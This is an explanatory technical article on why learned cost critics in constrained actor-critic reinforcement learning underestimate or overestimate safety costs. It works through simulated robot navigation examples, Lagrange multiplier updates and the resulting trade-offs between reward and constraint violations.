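# Bias in learned safety costs: correcting underestimation without needless caution in actor-critic reinforcement learning

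## Constrained reinforcement learning and the cost critic

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. After each action, its environment returns a number called the reward, and the agent changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Constrained (or safe) reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which signals harm or a broken rule, and limits how much cost the agent may accumulate. Because harm often occurs some time after the action that led to it, the agent has to predict future cost and use the prediction to choose its actions. Learned predictions of cost tend to be too low, which makes unsafe behaviour look safe. Corrections raise the predictions, but too large a correction makes the agent miss reward it could have earned safely.

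Instead of using a separate cost, a designer could subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against this because no formula converts a safety requirement into the right penalty before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. They also observe that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. A limit on cost specifies that point directly. It also lets us define excessive caution as giving up reward to stay far below the limit.

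### A robot among hazards

In one task from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks, a small robot must drive across a flat floor to a goal. When it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. Hazards are drawn as circles scattered across the floor. They don't physically block the robot, so it can drive straight through them on its way to the goal.

At each time step t, the state s_t consists of the robot's sensor readings, which give its own motion and the direction and distance of the goal and the hazards. The robot chooses an action a_t, which consists of two numbers, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Its policy π gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The environment then returns a reward r_t for progress towards the goal, with a bonus on arrival, and a cost c_t, which is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise.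 Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a new random layout.

Two sums describe how well a policy does:

J_R(π) = E[ r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … ]

J_C(π) = E[ c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + … ]

E stands for the average over many runs of the policy. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to the OpenAI suite, set γ to 0.99 for every algorithm tested, so a cost 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a cost now. The agent must maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost budget. Researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process.

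In the example task, keeping to the cost budget reduces the reward. Ji and colleagues trained proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, on the version with the simplest robot and a moderate number of hazards. PPO earned a reward of 26.3 per episode and spent 48 steps per episode in hazards, against a budget of 25. One of the constrained algorithms in the same comparison kept to the budget, at 22.9 steps, and earned 19.0.

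### One budget, two units

That budget of 25 is an undiscounted sum over an episode, but the learned estimates described below predict discounted cost, so the budget must be converted before the two can be compared. If the cost is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the budget is 0.025 per step. The discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99, so the discounted budget is about 0.025 × 100 = 2.5. Cutting the sum off at 1,000 steps changes it by less than one part in ten thousand.

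The conversion assumes that the steps in hazards are spread evenly over the episode. If the robot spent the first 25 steps in a hazard and none after that, the discounted cost from the start would be 22.2. If it spent only the last 25 there, the cost would be about 0.001. The conversion therefore suits a floor with hazards all over it better than a task whose danger comes at one known moment. It still matters because many papers define the constraint with discounting but report results against a limit of 25 per episode, as Ji and colleagues do. Comparing a discounted estimate directly with 25 would in effect allow 250 steps in hazards per episode.

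### How critics and actor learn

The agent trains neural networks to estimate the long-term cost and reward of its actions, because computing them exactly is infeasible in a task of this size. A cost critic estimates Q_c(s, a), the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A reward critic estimates Q_r(s, a), the same quantity for reward.

A critic learns from single steps. Suppose that the robot takes action a in state s, the environment returns cost c and the next state s′, and the policy would choose a′ there. The cost critic's target is then

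y = c + γ · Q_c(s′, a′)

with the critic's own current estimate standing in for Q_c on the right. Training nudges the estimate for (s, a) towards y. Say the robot drives over the edge of a hazard, incurs a cost of 1, and the critic puts the cost from the next step onwards at 6.0. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 6.0 = 6.94, and an earlier estimate of 5.0 moves up towards it. By many such steps the knowledge that a hazard is costly travels backwards, from the hazard itself to the states from which the robot tends to enter it. An error travels the same way: if 6.0 was too low, so is 6.94. To keep the targets from shifting with every update, many implementations compute them with a second copy of the critic that follows the first one slowly.

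The actor is the network that holds the policy. It improves by asking of each action how the critics' estimates would change if the action were slightly different, and moving in the direction that raises

Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)

The multiplier λ is a non-negative weight that sets how much reward offsets one unit of cost. The costs the robot actually incurs influence the actor's step only through the cost critic and λ.

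### Setting the multiplier

The Lagrangian method finds λ during training, where a penalty would have fixed it beforehand. It replaces the constrained problem with

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of E[ Q_r(s, a) − λ(Q_c(s, a) − d) ]

and alternates between two updates. First the actor improves the policy with λ held still. Then λ moves by a small step in proportion to the excess of cost over budget:

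λ ← max(0, λ + η(estimated cost − d))

where η is a learning rate. With a discounted budget of 2.5, an estimated cost of 3.5 and η = 0.1, λ rises by 0.1 and cost weighs a little more in the actor's next update. An estimate of 1.5 lowers λ by the same amount. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out how brittle the exact problem is: for any fixed policy the best λ is infinite if the estimated cost exceeds the budget and zero if it does not. Small steps soften that switch without removing it. Ji and colleagues report that a high η makes λ oscillate and a low one slows learning down, and that the starting value matters too, since a high one makes early exploration safer but can keep the agent from completing the task.

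### Old data and new data

An on-policy algorithm learns only from data collected by its current policy and discards that data after each update. An off-policy algorithm stores each transition (state, action, reward, cost, next state) in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it, so one visit to a hazard can be used in many updates. The action a′ in the target above then comes from the current policy, even if the robot took a different action when the data was collected.

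Safety is one reason to reuse old data. Ray and colleagues note that an agent that learns without a replay buffer or a model of its environment must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them. Their own on-policy runs took 10 million steps for the simpler robots and 100 million for a four-legged one. However, old data come from policies that behaved differently, so the critic has to judge actions of which the buffer may hold few examples. Wu and colleagues attribute larger estimation errors to this mismatch.

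Most work on cost estimates starts from one of three algorithms. SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that also rewards the actor for varied actions. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is on-policy. It recalculates how heavily to penalise cost at each update and limits how far the update can move the policy. PID Lagrangian keeps a running λ but sets it as an industrial controller would, using the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the rate of change. The plain update uses only the accumulated excess. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, describe the extra terms as a way to reduce overshoot and oscillation. In tests by Ji and colleagues, PPO with PID control went far over the cost budget less often than PPO with a plain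 multiplier, at similar reward.

### Rare costs and frequent costs

Experiments in this field mostly use two kinds of task. The first is navigation, which resembles the running example. Safety Gym has 18 constrained navigation tasks, which combine three robots (a simple one, a car and a four-legged walker) with three jobs (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) at two densities of obstacles. Even a careless agent may incur costs on few steps in these tasks, such as 48 in 1,000 (under 5%).

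The other kind rewards a simulated walking or swimming body for moving fast but sets a speed limit. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation, the cost is 1 on every step above the limit, which is half the top speed that PPO reached after a million training steps. An agent that ignores the limit exceeds it nearly all the time. For the four-legged "ant", Ji and colleagues measured a cost of 944 per 1,000-step episode under PPO.

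Results from Ji and colleagues suggest that velocity tasks are much easier to keep within budget than navigation tasks. Across eight constrained algorithms and six velocity tasks, only 4 of the 48 average costs exceeded 25, compared with 4 of 8 on the running example alone. Part of the gap is probably due to the rarity of costs in navigation, which leaves the critic little data to learn from, though Ji and colleagues stress that navigation layouts change randomly from episode to episode. Good results on speed limits alone are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle rare hazards. Wu and colleagues use speed itself as the cost in their velocity tasks, so their figures cannot be compared directly with counts of steps over the limit.

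### Why cost needs the more accurate estimate

The two critics have the same form and learn in the same way, but the agent can tolerate much larger errors in the reward critic than in the cost critic. Wu and colleagues explain that a reward estimate can be far from the truth and still be useful, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. If two routes to the goal are worth 12 and 10, and the critic estimates 7 and 5, the robot still prefers the better one. The cost estimate, however, is compared with a fixed budget. Suppose a policy's true discounted cost is 3.0, the estimate is 2.0 and the budget is 2.5. The policy is over budget, so λ should rise, but it falls because the estimate is under budget.

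The cost estimate affects both the actor's update and λ. Suppose that the cost critic is too low by exactly 1.0 for every state and action. At a given λ, the actor's update does not change, because a constant error does not affect how the actions' estimated costs compare. The error does harm only through λ, which can be adjusted as if the policy were within the limit when its true cost is above it. An error that varies from action to action also harms the actor's update, by making some dangerous action appear to have a lower cost than the alternatives.

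The contrast between the critics needs a qualification. When the actor weighs reward against cost, the order of the rewards no longer determines every choice, because the amount of reward gained by a costly action also matters. But adjusting λ can correct for an error in the overall scale of the rewards. If the reward critic halves every value, halving λ restores the same trade-off, and the λ update will reach that value provided that the cost estimate is right. No similar adjustment corrects for the cost critic's errors, because the budget d is fixed.

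Updating λ from measured costs instead of the critic's estimates keeps the critic's bias out of the update. Ji and colleagues' PID controller uses the measured cost of whole episodes, whereas Wu and colleagues' off-policy algorithm uses the critics' estimates, averaged over a batch from the replay buffer. Even with measured costs, the actor still learns from the critic, so it can still favor hazardous actions whose costs the critic underestimates.

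## Why a learned cost estimate comes out too low or too high

The bias of a cost estimate is the average of the estimate minus the true value, so a negative bias means underestimation. A cost critic can be unbiased for every action and still underestimate the cost of the action the agent takes, because choosing the action with the lowest estimate favours those whose errors happen to be negative. Other errors push the estimate up or down depending on the stage of training, the stored data or how the program builds its targets.

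### Choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose the robot has five possible actions in some state, each with a true discounted cost of 10. The critic's estimate for each action contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Although each estimate is correct on average, the smallest of five such errors averages 1.163 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest estimate averages 10 − 1.163 × 2 = 7.67. If the robot takes the action with the lowest estimate, it therefore underestimates the cost by 2.33 on average.

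The same holds for any errors ε_a that average zero:

E[ min over a of (Q_c(s, a) + ε_a) ] ≤ min over a of Q_c(s, a)

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) described this effect for reward, where it has the opposite sign, in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They studied Q-learning, whose target includes the highest estimate among the next actions. If the five actions above had true rewards of 10 and the same errors, the highest estimate would average 12.33. Reward comes out too high and cost too low because selection favours errors that make an action look good.

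Thrun and Schwartz calculated that the target is wrong by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average when n actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε. With five actions and a standard deviation of 2, this comes to 2.31γ, against 2.33γ for normal errors, so the shape of the error distribution hardly matters here. The number of actions matters more, since the lowest estimate in the example would average 8.87 with two actions and 6.27 with twenty.

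The bias also depends on how similar the actions' true costs are. If four of the five actions had a true cost of 20, the fifth would almost always have the lowest estimate, and the bias would nearly vanish. Thrun and Schwartz expected close to the full effect in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to places of about equal value, and much less in games, where few moves are good. The robot among hazards is usually closer to the navigation case, since turning a degree more or less rarely changes its future cost by much.

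### From a minimum to an actor

The robot's actions are continuous, so it cannot list them and pick the one with the lowest estimate. Training instead adjusts its actor in small steps, using the critics' estimates to set the direction. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) that such steps are enough to cause overestimation of reward. Gao and colleagues reversed the signs in that argument to show that they also cause underestimation of cost.

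Starting from the current policy, imagine two small updates of equal length, both intended to reduce cost. One follows the critic's estimate Q̂_c and produces the policy π̂. The other follows the true cost Q_c, which the agent doesn't know, and produces π. Averaged over states,

Q̂_c(s, π̂(s)) ≤ Q̂_c(s, π(s)) ≤ Q_c(s, π(s)) ≤ Q_c(s, π̂(s))

The left-hand inequality holds because π̂ was updated in the direction that lowers the estimated cost fastest, and the right-hand one holds because π was updated in the direction that lowers the true cost fastest. The middle one assumes that the critic does not overestimate the cost of π. Together, the three inequalities imply that the estimated cost of π̂, the policy the agent actually has, is at or below its true cost.

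The proof requires a deterministic policy. It also requires small steps, because the steepest direction guarantees the lowest point only nearby. If the two steps may differ in length, Fujimoto and colleagues need the stricter assumption that the critic is right on average for all policies a short way along the true direction. Gao and colleagues justify the middle inequality by the unavoidable noise in the critic, and a critic that is exactly right on average for π would also satisfy it. But if the critic already overestimates the cost of π, the chain of inequalities no longer holds, and the proof no longer establishes the sign of the bias.

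There is one more condition in the version for cost. Gao and colleagues consider an actor that only minimises cost, as it does when the policy is over budget. A Lagrangian actor maximises Q_r − λQ_c instead, so it favours actions for which the reward error minus λ times the cost error is high. Wu and colleagues accordingly tie the underestimation to a multiplier above zero. The five-action example shows how the bias grows with λ. Let all five actions have the same true reward and the same true cost, and let both critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The average cost error of the chosen action is then

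−2.33 · λ/√(1 + λ²)

This gives −0.23 for λ = 0.1, −1.64 for λ = 1 and −2.31 for λ = 10. For λ = 0 it gives zero, because the actor ignores the cost critic and does not select on its errors. However, if the two critics' errors are correlated, for instance because both lack data on the same actions, selecting for high reward estimates also selects cost errors, in a direction that depends on the correlation. Bias from an earlier period with λ above zero also disappears only gradually. Since λ rises when the policy appears to be over budget, selection on cost errors is strongest when the actor gives the most weight to reducing cost.

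How large can the bias from one update of the target be? Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, derived an upper limit for reward, in a setting like SAC's where the actor also gains from varied actions:

bias ≤ γ/(2α̃) · E[ max over a′ of σ²(s′, a′) ]

Here σ² measures the variance of the critic's estimates, and α̃ shrinks as the actor exploits the critic more fully. A higher learning rate for the actor raises the limit by lowering α̃. Doubling the standard deviation of the estimates quadruples the limit. For an actor that minimises cost in the same way, the limit applies to underestimation. The limit assumes that extreme errors are rare, and the actual bias may be well below it. Özalp also points out that each update during learning leads the actor to exploit different small errors, so the targets fluctuate even in an environment with no randomness.

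### Small errors add up through the target

Each target includes the critic's own estimate for the next step, so when selection makes that estimate too low, the targets for earlier states also become lower.

Suppose that the critic has reached a steady bias b and that, each time it forms a target, selection lowers the next estimate by a further δ. The bias must then satisfy

b = γ(b − δ), which gives b = −γδ/(1 − γ)

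With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bias is −0.99. A selection error equal to 0.4% of the discounted budget of 2.5 has grown to about 40% of that budget. Starting from zero, the bias reaches 63% of its final size after 100 rounds if the critic learns its target completely in each round.

A lower discount factor would limit the growth. At γ = 0.9, the same δ causes a bias of only −0.09. Thrun and Schwartz saw a similar dependence for reward in a simulated robot that had to reach a goal past an obstacle. Learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. With one type of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible final reward was 1. But a lower γ also makes the critic's estimate less useful for avoiding distant hazards, because at γ = 0.9 a hazard 50 steps ahead counts for only about half a percent of its cost.

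In practice the error differs from step to step. Fujimoto and colleagues write u for the amount by which the critic's output falls short of its target at a given step (they use a different letter), and show that the critic ends up estimating the discounted sum of rewards minus these shortfalls. For cost this becomes

Q̂_c(s_0, a_0) = E[ (c_0 − u_0) + γ(c_1 − u_1) + γ²(c_2 − u_2) + … ]

Shortfalls of opposite sign along the robot's path therefore cancel. Selection errors do not cancel, because they nearly all point the same way.

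An experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues suggests that much of the error in a critic's estimates comes from feedback between actor and critic. On a simulated hopping robot, they varied how quickly the copy of the critic that supplies the training targets tracked the critic itself. With the policy fixed, faster tracking made the estimates more volatile, but they settled at similar values regardless of speed. When the policy kept learning from the critic, fast tracking made the estimates diverge. The experiment concerned reward, but cost critics use the same kind of target.

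Underestimates of reward rarely enter later targets, because the actor avoids the actions concerned. Fujimoto and colleagues rely on this when they train two reward critics and use the smaller estimate in the target, accepting some underestimation to reduce overestimation. Underestimates of cost do spread, because the actor seeks out actions that seem safer than they are. Gao and colleagues note that overestimates of cost spread less, since the policy tends to avoid those actions. Overestimates may last longer, though, because the robot collects no data on a route it wrongly avoids, whereas driving repeatedly into a hazard it underestimates gives it data that can correct the critic.

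Copying code from a reward critic to a cost critic is therefore risky. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) argues that taking the smaller of two estimates makes learned reward values too low. In a cost target, taking the smaller estimate adds to the underestimation the actor already causes by selecting actions with low estimated costs. If the two estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, taking the smaller one lowers the result by another 1.13 on average, and taking the larger one raises it by the same amount.

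### Data from earlier policies

Old transitions stay valid after the policy changes, because the stored cost and next state depend on the environment and the action taken. The errors come from the estimate for the next action. If the robot used to drive slowly past hazards and now drives past them fast, the critic must extrapolate from slow driving. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that each training step reduces the error only on the batch it uses, with no guarantee for other states and actions.

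Extrapolation can push a cost estimate up or down, but it makes errors larger, and choosing the action with the lowest estimate turns larger errors into a lower estimate. If the standard deviation in the five-action example rises from 2 to 4, the lowest estimate falls from 7.67 to 5.35. Uneven data can also lead the agent to choose the wrong action. Suppose an often-tried route has a true cost of 10 and an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a rarely tried route has a true cost of 12 and an estimate with a standard deviation of 4. The second route will have the lower estimate about 31% of the time, and that estimate will then be far too low.

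Stored data can also bias the comparison with the budget, even if the critic is exact. Wu and colleagues update λ using a batch average that includes states visited by earlier policies. Suppose half of the states in the batch are close to hazards that the current policy no longer approaches, and their average future cost is 4.0. The other half are typical of the current policy and average 2.0. The batch average is then 3.0, which exceeds the budget of 2.5, so λ rises even though the current policy's own average is within the budget. If the earlier policies kept to safer places than the current one, the batch average is too low.

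### A critic that lags behind the policy

While the actor is changing, the critic's cost estimate partly reflects an earlier policy. The estimate is therefore too low when the policy is becoming riskier and too high when it is becoming safer.

The slow copy of the critic can make this lag much longer. After each update, the copy moves a fraction τ of the way towards the critic, and Fujimoto and colleagues set τ to 0.005. This alone would cause a delay of about 1/τ = 200 updates. But the critic's targets also depend on the copy, so each update closes only a fraction τ(1 − γ) of a gap that all states share. With γ = 0.99, this fraction is 0.00005, and closing 63% of the gap takes about 20,000 updates, even if the critic matches its targets perfectly.

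For example, suppose the policy's cost suddenly rises from 0.02 to 0.03 per step, spread evenly over the episode, so the true discounted cost goes from 2.0 to 3.0. The estimate takes almost 14,000 updates to pass 2.5, which is about 14 episodes at one update per environment step. Until then, λ falls even though the policy is over budget. If the cost later drops back to 0.02, the estimate stays above 2.5 for about as long.

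The gap closes faster when a change in cost affects only the next few steps, because the critic then relies less on the copy. Updating the copy faster would also shorten the lag, but it risks the divergence seen on the hopping robot. Fujimoto and colleagues instead updated the actor once for every two updates of the critics, which gives the critics more time to catch up. Updating everything more often per environment step would not have this effect, because the actor would also change faster.

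A training run may pass through both kinds of lag. While λ is still low and the robot is learning to reach goals, it may drive through more hazards, and the lagging critic underestimates the true cost. Once λ has risen and the robot begins to avoid hazards, the critic still lags and overestimates the cost.

### Limits of the network

A table with a separate entry for every state and action could in principle store each cost exactly. A neural network generalises, so changing its output for one state also changes it for others. Boyan and Moore (1994), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that replacing the table with such an approximator can produce an entirely wrong policy even in very benign cases. Thrun and Schwartz expected networks of fixed size to keep some error however long they train, so the noise that affects which action is selected would never quite disappear.

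Generalisation can also directly make the cost estimate too low in some states and too high in others. Suppose the future cost is 6 inside a small hazard and 1 on the floor around it, and the network cannot tell the two apart. If 20% of the data come from inside the hazard, the best single estimate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which is 4 too low inside and 1 too high outside. The average error over the data is zero, so checking only the average would not reveal these errors. The rarer the costly states are in the data, the closer the shared estimate is to the cost of the safe states.

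### Starting values and the end of an episode

Before training, a network's outputs are typically small random numbers around zero. Costs are never negative, so these outputs are too low wherever the true future cost is substantial. Gao and colleagues make this point with a formula for the error after m updates of a table entry:

remaining error = (1 − α)^m · initial error + the effect of errors in the targets

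where α is the step size. With α = 0.1, the factor on the initial error is 0.35 after 10 updates and 0.005 after 50. The second term fades more slowly, because the targets rest on estimates for later states that also started too low. The bias therefore lasts longest in states that the robot rarely visits. A designer who starts the outputs at a high value reverses the sign, and the critic then overestimates cost until data bring it down.

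The handling of time limits can add an error that training doesn't remove. When an episode ends because the robot has failed, no further costs follow, so the target should contain only the last cost. When it ends because 1,000 steps have passed, the hazards are still there, so the target should also include the estimate for the next state. Fujimoto and colleagues make this distinction in their code. If a program drops the next estimate in both cases, the robot, which can't sense the time, learns as if every step carried a 1-in-1,000 chance that all costs will end. With a cost of 0.025 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate settles at 0.025/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) = 2.27 instead of 2.5, which is 9% too low.

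### When the cost signal is itself an estimate

So far the environment has returned the true cost, but in some applications nobody can write down a cost function, so the agent learns one from people's judgements of its behaviour. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) reports that the learned cost tends to be too high when people judge whole segments of behaviour instead of single states. One likely reason is that a judgement of a segment doesn't show which step was unsafe, so harmless steps are assigned a cost too. In a goal task with feedback on every state, the learned cost closely matched the true one given enough data, but it was slightly too high in a task of driving in a circle with feedback on whole trajectories.

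A critic trained on a cost that is too high will also overestimate, even if it adds no error of its own. If the designer knew the size of the bias, they could raise the budget by that amount to compensate without loss of safety. Raising it by more would remove the safety guarantee.

### The sources and their signs

Several of these errors usually act at once, and they can partly cancel. A critic may therefore be unbiased on average only because overestimation from lag offsets underestimation from selection. Such a critic will become biased when the policy stops getting safer.

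| Source | Sign of the bias | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of actions with low estimated cost | Too low | λ above zero; strongest with noisy estimates and many similar actions |
| Accumulation through the target | Same sign as the repeated error; too low for selection | Grows as γ approaches 1 |
| Smaller or larger of two critics in the cost target | Too low for the smaller, too high for the larger | Greater when the critics disagree more |
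| Extrapolation from old data | No fixed sign alone; too low once the actor selects on it | Current policy takes actions that are rare in the buffer |
| Budget check averaged over stored states | Too high or too low | Earlier policies visited riskier or safer states than the current one |
| Critic lag | Too low as the policy grows riskier, too high as it grows safer | Fast-changing actor, slow target copy, γ close to 1 |
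| Generalisation by the network | Too low in small costly regions, too high beside them | Network cannot separate costly states from safe ones |
| Starting values near zero | Too low | Early training and rarely visited states |
| Time limit treated as a true ending | Too low | Costs would continue after the cut-off |
| Cost learned from feedback on segments | Too high | People judge stretches of behaviour, not single states |

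## What an error in either direction does to safety and reward

If a cost critic is wrong by the same amount everywhere, and the agent sets its multiplier from the critic, the agent trains exactly as if its budget were different. Call the bias b. The update of λ becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) + b − d)) = max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − (d − b)))

and the right-hand side is the update of an unbiased agent with a budget of d − b. The actor's update is the same for both agents, since a constant error does not affect it. As long as the budget limits what the agent does, a bias of −1 leads to a true cost 1 above the budget, and a bias of +1 to a true cost 1 below it.

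### The reward price of a bias

Suppose a robot chooses only its speed v. Its discounted reward is 10v, its discounted cost is 5v², and its budget for that cost is 5. For a given multiplier λ, the actor maximises 10v − λ · 5v², which gives v = 1/λ. Training then adjusts λ until the estimated cost equals the budget.

| Bias b | Effective budget d − b | Final λ | Speed | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
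| −1 | 6 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 10.95 | 6 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 5 |
| +1 | 4 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 8.94 | 4 |
| +4 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 4.47 | 1 |

The best reward for a budget d is 10√(d/5), which has slope 1 at d = 5. This slope equals λ*, the value at which λ settles without bias, because the actor stops speeding up when one more unit of cost would add only λ units of reward. Near d = 5, each unit of budget is therefore worth about λ* in reward, so a small overestimate b lowers the reward by about λ*b. For b = +1 this predicts a loss of 1, and the actual loss is 1.06.

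For b = +4, the estimated loss is 4 and the actual loss is 5.53. The estimate is too low for large errors because the curve gets steeper as the budget shrinks. In principle, the curve can't get flatter as the budget shrinks, because an agent that may pick one of two policies at random before each episode can always get the average of their rewards at the average of their costs. Each further unit of overestimation therefore reduces reward by at least as much as the one before.

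The final λ roughly indicates how much return the agent gives up for each unit the cost budget is tightened, but if the critic is biased, it reflects the trade-off at the shifted budget. This trade-off differs between tasks. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the trade-off between return and cost for eight safety tasks and found the results highly sensitive to λ. The slope of such a curve at the budget is λ*.

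The approximation fails at both extremes. If the robot's motor limited it to a speed of 0.8, its cost could never exceed 3.2, and λ* would be zero. Underestimation would then have no effect, and neither would overestimation until it exceeded 1.8. But a bias above +5 makes the effective budget negative, so even a robot that stands still appears to be over budget, and λ rises without limit. In the hazard task, where the discounted budget is 2.5, any overestimate above 2.5 has the same effect.

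Overestimation can keep the agent safe even if its size varies. If the estimated cost of every policy is at or above its true cost, every policy that appears to meet the budget does meet it. But Wu and colleagues point out that this leaves fewer policies to choose from and may exclude the best one.

### A bias that differs between states

A bias that varies is worse than a constant one because it also changes which actions look best. Suppose the robot spends half its time among obstacles at speed v₁ and half on open floor at speed v₂. Its reward is 5v₁ + 5v₂ and its cost is 2.5v₁² + 2.5v₂². With a budget of 5, the best choice is still a speed of 1 in both places, which gives a reward of 10.

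Now suppose the critic estimates half the true cost among obstacles and one and a half times the true cost on open floor. At a speed of 1 in both places, the errors cancel and the total estimate of 5 is correct. However, the actor speeds up where the estimate is too low and slows down where it is too high. If λ is adjusted using the critic's estimate, the robot settles at v₁ = 1.73 and v₂ = 0.58. The estimated cost is still 5, but the true cost is 8.33. The robot earns a reward of 11.55, but with accurate estimates it could have earned 12.91 at the same true cost.

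If λ follows the true cost instead, the robot settles at v₁ = 1.34 and v₂ = 0.45. It keeps to the budget but earns a reward of only 8.94. A constant bias of +1 reduced the reward by the same amount but also lowered the true cost to 4, whereas here the robot is no safer.

An error that depends on the state but not on the action does not affect the choice between actions in that state, but it does affect earlier choices, because the target for an earlier action includes the next state's estimated cost. If the critic is 2 too low in one possible next state and correct in another, the target for the action leading to the first is too low by 2γ, or 1.98 when γ = 0.99.

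### When the multiplier moves the wrong way

In the speed example with a bias of −1, the multiplier λ falls when it should rise if the true cost is between 5 and 6, because the estimate is still under the budget of 5. The robot speeds up until the true cost reaches 6, where λ stops changing. A constant bias thus leads to a steady violation but does not itself cause oscillation.

Oscillation arises when the error changes over time, as when the critic lags behind the policy. Suppose the actor adapts to each new λ at once, but the critic closes only 0.00005 of the gap to the true cost per update, as in the earlier calculation for a slow target copy. With η = 0.0001, small deviations from the budget of 5 turn into swings that last about 28,000 updates, each about half the size of the one before. When the robot has slowed enough, the estimate is still too high, so λ keeps rising and the robot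 slows further. The same happens in reverse when it speeds up. During these swings, λ moves the wrong way about 46% of the time.

Lowering η to 0.000001 removes the swings, but the robot then takes about 70,000 updates to correct most of an error. During training, the policy keeps changing for other reasons, so new swings can begin before old ones have faded. When Wu and colleagues removed a stabilising term, an augmented Lagrangian, from their algorithm, they saw severe oscillation, and both reward and constraint satisfaction suffered.

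### Estimated cost or measured cost

How much of this applies to an agent depends on which number its program compares with the budget. OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses measured cost. Its SAC-Lagrangian code updates λ from the average cost of logged episodes, after an optional warm-up period. The cost critic appears only in the actor's loss, multiplied by λ. The library's Lagrangian versions of PPO, TD3 and DDPG do the same. OmniSafe's PID controller also takes the average episode cost as its input. FSRL, another library, updates λ from an entry called "cost" in its training statistics, which also appears to be measured cost.

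Wu and colleagues' algorithm instead uses the critic's average over stored data. The released code, *CAL* (zifanwu, 2024), averages cautious estimates for the actions the robot took at the time, which may differ from what the current policy would do. If earlier policies drove faster past hazards, their speed still raises λ.

This code also updates λ with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. A small persistent error therefore moves λ about as fast as a large one, so the gradient's sign matters more than its size. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a persistent wrong sign can halve λ in roughly 3,000 updates. That would take about 150 environment steps in most of Wu and colleagues' tasks, where they made 20 updates per step.

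When λ is updated from measured cost, a constant bias in the cost critic has no effect, because it changes neither λ nor the actor's gradient. An error that scales all cost estimates equally has no effect once λ has adjusted, and the same is true of a scaling error in the reward critic. Only errors that change how actions compare with each other have a lasting effect, as in the example with obstacles and open floor.

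Gao and colleagues found that the critics of CPO and PID Lagrangian consistently underestimated cost during training, and they attribute the frequent violations to this. But a uniform underestimate can't explain a lasting violation if the PID controller follows measured cost, as OmniSafe's does, because λ would rise until the measured cost met the budget. In that case, either the errors must have differed between actions or λ must have reacted too slowly.

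Some algorithms combine the two numbers, which can reverse the sign of the effect. Gao and colleagues' own PID variant adds a predicted change to the current policy's cost. The prediction uses a critic V, which estimates the future cost from each state, and includes the term (γV(s′) − V(s))/(1 − γ). If V is too high by a constant b, this term changes by (γb − b)/(1 − γ) = −b. A constant underestimate of 1 therefore raises the predicted cost by 1 and makes the agent more cautious.

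Measured cost can also move λ in the wrong direction, because it comes from few episodes. Suppose the robot gets stuck in a hazard in one episode out of 20, for 600 steps at a cost of 1 per step, and otherwise incurs no cost. Its average cost is 30 per episode, which is over the budget of 25. But a sample of ten episodes will contain no cost about 60% of the time, and λ will then fall when it should rise. These errors average out over many samples, whereas a biased critic keeps pushing λ in the same direction.

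### Which errors correct themselves

Overestimates of safety cost can outlast underestimates, because the robot gathers little data on actions it avoids. Suppose each trial of an action removes a tenth of the remaining error in its estimate. Seven trials then remove about half the error. If the robot takes an avoided action only 1% of the times it could, it needs about 700 opportunities to complete those seven trials.

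Larger overestimates also last longer, because the robot tries the action less often and has fewer chances to correct the estimate. SAC trains its policy to choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(score/temperature), where the score is Q_r − λQ_c and the temperature sets how strongly SAC favours variety. With λ = 2 and a temperature of 1, overestimating an action's cost by 2 makes the robot choose it about 55 times less often relative to the alternatives, and overestimating it by 4 makes that about 3,000 times.

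A replay buffer weakens this asymmetry. Suppose the robot entered a narrow passage early in training and hit hazards beyond it because it steered badly. The transitions into the passage are still in the buffer, and their targets now use the improved policy's actions. If the critic is accurate for the states beyond the passage, the estimated cost of entering it can fall without another visit. Replay doesn't help with a passage the robot has never entered.

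A critic's cost estimates can stay too low on average even though the agent keeps correcting individual errors. Once data correct the estimate for one action, the actor moves to another action whose cost is still underestimated.

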